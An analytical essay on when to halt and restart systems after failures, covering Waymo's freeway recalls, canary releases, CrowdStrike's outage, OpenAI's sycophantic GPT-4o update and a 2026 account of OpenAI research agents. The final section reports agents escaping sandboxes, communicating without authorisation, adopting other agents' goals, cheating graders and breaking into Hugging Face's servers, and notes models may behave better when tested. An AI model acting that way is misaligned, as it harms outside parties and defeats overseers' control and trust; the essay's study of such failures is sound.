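Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures and response to them. Waymo did not specify the measures. They may have included routing cars away from closures that road authorities had announced, which would not require changing the driving software.

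Waymo reported no restriction between 11 and 20 April. A rule that stopped freeway driving after any entry into a closed lane would probably have prevented the five entries on 19 April. It would also have taken cars off the freeway for at least eight days because of one car's mistake, which might have looked excessive on 12 April.

### May: cones in the Bay Area

By 18 May, Waymo's cars were driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo did not report when the April restriction ended, or whether it had ever applied there. On 18 May, seven cars left the open lane and drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said its software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

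One rider, Elliot Slade, posted a video and wrote that the car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over the car before this began. If so, the operator did not prevent the incident and may have contributed to it.

The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the root causes "could be identified and appropriately addressed". Waymo told the public that it was pausing freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to build "recent technical learnings" into its software. It did not mention any particular incident.

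### The June fix

On 1 June Waymo's Safety Board, another internal body, reviewed the problem and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. A week later it decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported a total of at least 13 entries into construction zones.

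In the first version of the form, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. The version of 2 July was more specific. According to Waymo, the new software:

- recognises freeway construction zones better
- gives them more weight relative to other hazards
- slows the car when it detects that it may be in one
- responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in one.

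Waymo had also improved how it identified planned closures in advance, and its remote staff could do more to help a car that entered one.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The last cars received the update by 29 June. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that public freeway rides did not return until the end of July, starting in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles due to follow within days. Waymo did not explain the five-week gap, but it was probably driving on freeways without public passengers during that time.

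The May pause covered four metropolitan areas. By November Waymo was also driving on freeways in a fifth, Austin, so it had apparently both restarted and expanded the service.

### November: the state steps in

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow or hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

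In April and May, Waymo's committee met the day after several cars entered closed lanes. In November, at least one Waymo car was still on a Bay Area freeway the day after that month's incident, and there is no public record of Waymo pausing freeway driving before the state acted.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order became public only on 17 November (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo said it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

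The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the requirements. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is built to handle. The restriction will stay if the DMV's review finds remaining deficiencies, or if new information shows that freeway driving is still an imminent hazard. The DMV has not set a date for its decision.

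On 19 November Waymo filed two more federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs the traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for the intersection problem. Waymo called the recalls standard steps and said nobody had reported a collision or injury linked to the closed-lane problem.

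*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times before the freeway recall, and that the company had no final fix when it filed. If all 11 entries came after the June restart, eight were in addition to the three on Route 101. The cars were still off the freeways at the end of November.

### Three standards for restarting

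| Restriction | Condition for restarting | Who decides | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Operational mitigations in place | Waymo | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| May | Root causes identified and addressed | Waymo | Three cars entered a closure on 5 November |
| November | Evidence that the cars handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations safely | California DMV | Cars still off freeways at the end of November |

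The April standard is the easiest to meet, because a company can put a measure in place without showing that it works. Even a measure that works may prevent only one kind of failure. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs on ramps and into planned closures, while in the Bay Area they entered from the next lane by driving between cones. Waymo could have fixed the ramp problem and still had the May failures.

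The May standard requires more, but it works only if the company has found the right cause. The federal form has a field for describing the cause, which Waymo left blank in both June and July. Waymo may have known more than it wrote, but elsewhere on the form it cited wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, which are different faults. A car with the first fault detects the closure but enters anyway to avoid something else, while a car with the second fails to recognise that the lane is closed. Waymo did not report which cars had which fault, so outsiders cannot check whether the fix matched the faults.

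The DMV's condition concerns what the cars can do, whatever caused the earlier failures. A convincing explanation would not be enough to meet it, but Waymo could meet it without a complete one, much as Intellia restarted its trials before anyone knew what had caused the liver reactions. This makes it the strongest of the three standards. It also takes the decision away from Waymo, which loses money while its cars are off the freeway.

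It still has weaknesses. Waymo will supply the evidence, and the DMV has not announced how many closures the cars must handle or how many failures it would accept. A regulator may also be too slow to lift a restriction, because people will blame it for the next crash but are unlikely to thank it for shorter journeys. Publishing a threshold in advance would help with both problems.

The federal recall was not an outside check of this kind, because federal law does not require NHTSA to approve a remedy before a manufacturer uses it. NHTSA (2026) sent Waymo a letter acknowledging the recall and asking it to confirm the details. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Groveman referred to earlier "restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. It is not public whether the DMV examined the June fix before Waymo restarted.

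### What could have shown in June that the fix was incomplete

The obvious test is to replay the sensor recordings from the 13 known entries and see whether the new software stays out of the closed lanes. Waymo very likely did this. Failing the test would show that the fix is inadequate, but passing it would be only weak evidence that the fix works. Even if the 13 entries were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 21% at similar closures. But the entries occurred on only three dates, and cars that fail at the same closure on the same night may be repeating one mistake. With three independent cases, the upper bound is 63%.

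Waymo therefore needed to test the fix on closures its engineers had not used to develop it. It could build some on a test track, with cones spaced too widely, signs missing or a truck blocking the view. It could test others on real freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, counting a failure each time the specialist had to keep the car out of a closed lane. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without a failure. That would take a lot of freeway driving, but simulation could help find the weak points first.

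Near misses would have produced evidence faster than entries into closures. For example, a car has a near miss if it recognises a closure only 20 metres before the cones and stays out. Waymo could have compared how far away its cars recognised closures before and after the update, along with sudden lane changes near cones and calls to remote staff. These records would serve the same purpose as the hospital's log of corrected drafts.

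According to Waymo's description of the fix, the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and its improved response to emergency vehicles depends on the same detection. If the car fails to recognise the zone, which was one of the original faults, neither safeguard will work. Engineers could also have tested this in simulation by switching off the detection to see what the car would do. If it drove on at full speed, the new safeguards were not independent of the fault they were supposed to contain.

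The June improvement to how Waymo's cars respond to emergency vehicles was also narrow. Waymo reported improving the response when a car detects a possible construction zone, but police can hold back traffic anywhere. The failure on 6 November happened during a traffic break, so the improvement may not have applied. A reviewer of the July form could have asked why Waymo had limited the improvement this way, although the question is easier to think of in hindsight.

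The weeks between 25 June and the return of public rides were another possible test of the fix. In the spring, the three dates with known entries were 18 or 19 days apart on average. If the fix had done nothing and Waymo drove as much as before, the chance of 35 days without an entry would be about 15%, so a clean record would be moderately good evidence of an improvement. If Waymo drove only a tenth as much, the chance would be 83%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence. Waymo has not published how far its cars drove on freeways during those weeks or how many closures they encountered.

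The fix may well have helped. At the spring rate, entries would have occurred on about seven dates in the 133 days from 25 June to 5 November. If the entries on Route 101 were the first after the restart, the rate had fallen sharply, though not far enough. The dates of the 11 entries behind the November recall would help show whether it had.

Waymo also has not released its test results or the failure rate it was prepared to accept, or said whether the November cars had the same fault as the May cars. Outsiders would need these facts to judge the June decision. Waymo may have had good evidence and been unlucky, but outsiders cannot tell whether a restart was careful if the company publishes only a list of changes.

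### Does a good average answer a repeated failure?

Waymo has a serious argument in its defense. It said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and in May it said its cars safely navigated construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day". It can also cite the 82% reduction in injury crashes across its driverless miles. Potter reports that Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes and called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents".

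The lack of injuries is reassuring, but there have been only 16 entries, 13 from the spring and three on Route 101. If none of them hurt anyone, and each had the same chance of doing so, that chance could still be as high as 17%. The outcome also depended on where the workers happened to be standing.

Waymo's figure of 10,000 construction zones a day is the wrong denominator for the seven failures at freeway closures on 18 May. It would give a success rate of 99.93%, but it is not limited to freeways, and most of the zones were probably on city streets, where Waymo does most of its driving. Waymo has not published how many of that day's passages were at freeway closures. If there were 100, for example, the cars failed at 7% of them.

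The crash average has a similar limitation. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and the analysis ends in June 2026, after its cars had been off freeways for much of the spring. Most of the miles must come from ordinary streets, so the average does not show how the cars behave at a freeway closure.

Even serious harm at closures would barely change the average. Suppose human drivers would have caused 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars caused 180, a reduction of 82%. If ten of its cars had also each injured a road worker in a closed lane, the total would be 190 and the reduction 81%. Waymo could still advertise an excellent record even though a fault it already knew about had injured ten people.

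The people injured would also differ from those who benefit most. Passengers choose to take a Waymo and get a safer ride, but a road worker behind a row of cones has made no such choice and relies on drivers to respect the closure. It seems reasonable to expect Waymo to protect that worker from a known fault even if its passengers are safer than with a human driver.

Waymo could fairly reply that human drivers enter closed lanes too. Testing that argument would require comparing the rate of entries per closure for Waymo's cars and for people driving past the same cones. If Waymo's cars did much better, the DMV would have less reason to keep them off freeways, though it might still object to a fault that thousands of cars share. Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of error on one day, whereas a person's misreading of a row of cones usually affects only that person's driving.

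The average is useful, however, for deciding whether Waymo should be on the road at all. If its cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes, withdrawing them from the streets because of a freeway fault would send many passengers back to human-driven cars, and more people would probably get hurt.

### Closing the freeways and leaving the streets open

The DMV's order takes both the fault and the average into account. It removes the cars from freeways, where they entered closures, but lets the street service continue, with more than half a million trips a week. Only five of the metropolitan areas where Waymo operates had freeway service.

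This kind of restriction can work even when the root cause is unknown. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. The boundary is easy to enforce because every freeway is on the map. The hospital in the first section has no such boundary for its dosing errors.

The restriction makes longer trips slower, especially on the peninsula south of San Francisco, where Technopolis News reports that freeway routes had sharply shortened trips of 45 minutes to more than an hour. Some passengers will drive themselves, and some Waymo cars will make the same journey on streets with more pedestrians and crossings. The restriction therefore moves some risk elsewhere, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

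It also assumes the problem is confined to freeways, and there are signs that it may not be. Waymo's other November recall concerned police hand signals at intersections, which are mostly on streets that remain open to its cars. In May, the company suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after cars drove into flooded areas. It had issued a recall over flooding only two weeks earlier, according to SFist.

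Ramp signs, cones, traffic breaks, hand signals and floodwater all indicate that a normally open road is temporarily closed. Waymo's cars may have a general difficulty with such changes, or these may be separate faults that look alike. If the difficulty is general, the freeway order covers only the part of it where speeds are highest. The DMV could check by asking Waymo for its street record on temporary closures and police directions as well as its freeway tests. A poor street record would be a reason to extend the restriction. If the record is good, it becomes more plausible that the remaining fault is specific to freeways.

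## Staged software releases and the ChatGPT update withdrawn in 2025

Software companies can usually respond to a bad update with a rollback, which returns users to the previous version and is quicker than the freeway restrictions that Waymo and the DMV used. Many also limit the damage beforehand with a canary release, in which they send a new version to a small share of users and compare results before releasing it more widely.

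### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, part of the company's published guidance on reliability engineering, describes a process with four main steps:

1. Engineers send a small share of traffic, such as 5%, to the new version, called the canary. The rest stays on the old version, which serves as the control.
2. They compare the two on a few measures of problems that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Google suggests no more than about a dozen.
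3. They wait until the canary has handled a representative mix of requests. This should include busy periods, because some faults appear only under heavy load.
4. If the canary does about as well as the control, the release system sends it more traffic, often in several stages. If it does much worse, the system pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts an engineer.

In Google's example, the new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, which raises the failure rate of the whole service by only one percentage point. Limiting the traffic protects most users, but engineers who watch only the overall rate may miss the problem. They have to measure each version separately and run both at the same time. If they compared Monday's results on the new version with Sunday's on the old one, they could mistake a change in how people use the service for a fault.

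A canary can produce a false alarm because it often shares databases and other equipment with the control, and a problem there may have nothing to do with the update. A bad canary can also slow down the control through this shared equipment, so both get worse and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends setting absolute limits as well.

Canary releases prevent many ordinary failures. Waze, the navigation company, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a configuration change made without a canary release. Engineers were "pretty sure" that the change was harmless, but it disabled YouTube for 13 minutes.

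### Error budgets

Besides testing each release with a canary, a team can set an error budget, which limits how much the whole service may fail over a longer period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 failures. Once the service exceeds the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. It does this because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

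Setting the budget also settles in advance a disagreement between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the two teams agree on the budget and use the monitoring system to track how much of it has been used. Developers then have a reason to slow down before the budget runs out. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

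Thurgood's policy is unusually clear about when releases may resume, but the condition is weak. Failures drop out of the count after four weeks, so a team could regain permission to release just by waiting. Google Cloud describes a policy that also considers the cause. Reliability engineers block releases if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause.

Error budgets work badly for rare, serious harm. If the hospital from the first section adopted a 99.9% target, it could have ten failures in 10,000 orders. One tenfold overdose would use 10% of the budget, and Thurgood's policy requires a formal review only when one incident uses more than 20%. Google distinguishes between an address book that sometimes fails to load profile pictures and one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, it considers it appropriate to take the whole service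 down while engineers investigate. The hospital would need a separate rule for overdoses.

### What a canary can miss

If each use fails with probability r, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

| True failure rate | Canary of 1,000 uses | Canary of 10,000 uses | Canary of 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
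| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 uses may not appear in a canary release of 10,000 uses. If the company then releases the update to a service with ten million uses a day, it should expect about 1,000 such failures on the first day. By the rule of three, the canary would need about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Engineers may also overlook a failure that does appear. Suppose the old version fails one request in 1,000 for ordinary reasons, such as a lost connection. A canary of 10,000 requests will have about ten of these failures. If the new version also shows one person's medical record to a stranger, the total rises to eleven, which looks normal. The engineers would notice only if they counted that kind of failure separately, or if the stranger complained.

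### Tests that allow constant checking

Clinical researchers adjust their thresholds because repeated looks at the data produce false alarms. The problem is worse in software, where engineers can check again after every request. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that developers at Netflix kept rerunning tests that are valid only if run once. The researchers simulated 100 canary releases in which the old and new versions were identical, and checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 releases, while the researchers' own sequential test raised none.

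Their test uses a wider margin of error than usual. For each version, it estimates what share of videos start within one second, within two seconds and so on. With n observations, the usual 95% margin around these shares is √(ln 40 / 2n), which is valid if the data are checked only once. The test's sequential margin is about 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 8.3) / n), where e is about 2.718, and it holds at every sample size at once. After 1,000 observations, the usual margin is 4.3 percentage points and the sequential one is 8.7. The test reports a difference when the two versions' ranges no longer overlap for some start time.

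Small differences take longer to detect with the wider margin, but large ones still appear quickly. At Netflix, the test took about 11 seconds to catch a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices, and about 65 seconds to catch one that delayed the start of videos. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

Engineers also decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, and the canary passes once the test can rule out anything larger. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies similar methods to counts of errors. Neither approach can do much with a single unexplained event, for the same reason that comparing groups in a drug trial can't.

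### CrowdStrike's update in July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the smaller content updates that specify which suspicious behaviour the software should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released a faulty content update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it 78 minutes later. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

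CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a content update that called for 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software had never tried to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the software read past the end of the input list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had released the July update partly because the new type of content had passed a stress test in March and four updates in March and April had worked as expected. But neither the test nor those updates made the software read the 21st input, so they could not have revealed this fault, and more updates of the same kind would not have revealed it either. A record of successful tests and updates is evidence against a fault only if they could have triggered it.

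A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault, probably even with only a hundred machines, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the update. CrowdStrike had a reason to move quickly, since attackers keep changing their methods and a delay can leave customers unprotected. But waiting an hour would probably have done customers little harm, because this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

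CrowdStrike now sends each content update to a canary group and then to increasingly larger groups, gathering data after each step before continuing. Customers can choose when and where to install the updates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

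OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update before launch. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no pre-launch test for it.

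OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague feeling that something was wrong. It relied on the metrics and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

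A larger A/B test would probably have made the wrong decision look even safer. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training, and the A/B test measured the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on that test, however many people take part. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The expert testers helped because they judged the model by something other than whether users liked it.

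OpenAI also rolled out the update too fast for the stages to help. The update reached all users by Friday, but OpenAI did not recognise the problem until Sunday. If it had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million of its 500 million users would have had the sycophantic version, assuming that 5% was typical of the whole.

### Which signals can now block a launch

Before the rollback, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as formal reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests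 for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

This is a substantial change, because OpenAI can now stop a launch before anyone can name the fault. California's DMV has moved in the opposite direction and no longer collects reports of test drivers' unease. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) praised the second account as similar to a good outage review. The account explains the mistake clearly, but it is not yet a stop rule, because OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, who decides whether their objection is enough, or what would clear the model afterwards.

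Testers' impressions will sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about harmless updates. A low threshold for delaying an update still seems reasonable in this case. If OpenAI delays a personality update by a week, users keep a version they already know, whereas a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day.

### Acting before the cause is known

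OpenAI began its rollback on Monday, and by Friday it still had only an "early assessment" of the cause. It thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own might have caused the problem together. The rollback reversed all of them, so OpenAI did not need to know which ones were responsible.

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), an O'Reilly essay by a Google engineer, recommends that every service have one or two remedies of this kind ready. Mace argues that finding a cause is hard to speed up, so teams should measure how long they take to reduce the harm rather than to fix the fault. A rollback is particularly useful because the previous version already has a record with real users. The team can restore that version before it has explained the fault, but it needs the explanation before releasing the update again.

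Rollback stops a bad version from doing more harm, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened. By then, an AI agent may have sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file. A stranger may have read someone's medical record, or a patient may have taken an overdose. Google notes that its calculations about canaries cover failed requests and exclude incidents such as data leaks. Sending an update to only 5% of users reduces the number of people whose data might leak, but it does not help those whose data has already leaked.

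CrowdStrike's revert protected machines that had not yet received the update, but many of those that had already crashed needed repair one at a time. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows sensors to be online again.

Reverting the content update removed only the trigger. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs had been in the software since February, and another content update could have triggered another failure. CrowdStrike blocked such updates while engineers added the missing safety check, and it planned to make the corrected software generally available by 9 August. A company that rolls back an AI model may find that the fault was already in the previous version and that the update only made it appear more often.

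Some systems have no previous version to restore. The hospital was in the first month of its trial when the overdose happened, so its only fallback was for doctors to write every order themselves.

Companies can automate part of the decision. The Australian Government's *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, part of a standard for AI in public agencies, recommends automatic rollback after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance. A person has to decide what to do about any other failure, which will include most anomalies unless the agency has defined critical failures by their harm, as the first section suggested for the hospital.

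### Deployment corrections for AI models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, applied ideas from cybersecurity to dangerous behaviour in AI models that are already in use. They proposed that developers prepare five kinds of restriction:

- blocking certain users, or allowing only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering some of its abilities
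- forbidding some uses, such as those where a failure could do serious harm
- shutting the model down.

Developers would set the triggers in advance and decide who may act on them. O'Brien and colleagues want a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering the model's answers, and a high one for shutdown, because false alarms harm users and the company. Customers in safety-critical work would need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow for emergency restrictions, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

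In one invented case, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. An automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who are still affected. While the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down because the problem is large and nobody knows the cause. Investigators later find that the model had hijacked other people's requests to get more computing power for a task. The company checks whether an older model would do the same before bringing it back.

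The case shows how a partial restriction can leave the most important users exposed, and why an older model is not always a safe fallback. In this case, the security team also has the authority that Biotrial's duty doctors in Rennes had no clear instruction to use.

O'Brien and colleagues are less specific about restarting. They want an "extremely high bar" for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with extensive testing and preferably outside reviewers, but they do not say how many tests it should pass or what failure rate would be acceptable. Their proposals do not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot restrict copies that other people run.

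Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds a timetable. Within an hour of declaring an incident, a company should be able to take at least one step to contain it, even without knowing the cause. It extends the protection to similar cases over the first day, then tries to fix the source over the following days or weeks. Microsoft warns that an investigation may find several contributing factors rather than a single defect.

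After each stage, the company watches the system until explicit criteria for ending the watch period are met. One successful test is not enough, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the hospital's system would repeat the tenfold error on 5% of attempts at the same order. If engineers changed nothing and tried the order once more, the system would still pass 95% of the time. They would need 59 correct drafts in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate on that order had fallen below 5%. Even then, they would know little about other orders, so Microsoft advises testing a fix on varied inputs. Microsoft lets the operator decide how many tests to run and how long each watch period lasts.

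## OpenAI's research agents in 2026: stopping and restarting

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide several times whether to stop or restart AI agents that had acted outside their limits. The agents ran on research models that OpenAI was training and testing internally, in isolated computer environments called sandboxes, often without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Even so, in July the agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

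Most of the chronology up to July comes from a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI released on 26 August.

### Two warnings and a quick repair

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission to do either. The leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the messages.

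On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They saw that agents were communicating through a shared internal service and using it to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The mistake was understandable, because a test of hacking ability produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking. But the agents' task was to attack the software in the test, and the shared service was not part of the test. A rule against any contact beyond the sandbox would have let the on-call staff distinguish this activity from the expected attacks without judging how dangerous it was.

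Late on 4 July, agents used the service so heavily that it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI had treated the outage as a security fault. It later wrote that when the tests resumed, the wider implications were "not yet understood". The repair closed particular routes, but the models still tended to look for new ones. Some of the agents involved had trained while the earlier routes were open, and rebuilding a service could not remove anything they had learned from that.

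Anyone reviewing the restart could have asked whether people elsewhere in the company had seen agents behave this way before, and the team from May could have answered. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but says "should have" in the shorter account.

### Eleven days without an alarm

Between 10 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems using login credentials they had found on the internet and flaws in the company's software. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

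On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network, where agents had gained access to 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

For eleven days after the agents got out again, OpenAI knew of no serious event since its restart. A count of clean exposure would have included those days, even though the worst of the break-in happened during them. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests.

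### What the investigation found

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting goals from other agents. CrowdStrike helped validate the security findings. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour.

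ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer to their task by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

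This account explains far more than Waymo disclosed about its freeway failures, or than Intellia knew when its trials resumed, but it is still a list of contributing factors. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It says only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened later.

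When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggested an immediate remedy, since much of the protection already existed but OpenAI had not applied it to internal tests.

### Clearing one workload at a time

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume safely. It prioritized safety and alignment research, which could help produce the evidence for later restarts.

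This approach is slower than a single decision for everything, but it lets low-risk work resume without waiting for the most dangerous work. It also requires a complete list of what is running. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the responsible family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety.

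OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI therefore had a stop rule in August, but it applied to a model's abilities and not to its unauthorised actions. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Much of it dated from 2023, so it probably needed revision, but outsiders will find it hard to judge a restart against a rule that is changing.

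### "More evidence of alignment"

After the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It said it would first use smaller runs and tests to establish "more evidence of alignment", meaning that its models act as intended and respond to human oversight. This is a better condition than a fixed number of weeks, since waiting alone does not make a model safer. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

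OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing this condition. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place. This explanation is closer to Waymo's April standard, which required a measure to exist, than to a demonstration that the models had changed.

OpenAI published some evidence about Astra in the same post. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report the number of tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and the July agents had reasoned at length about how OpenAI would grade them.

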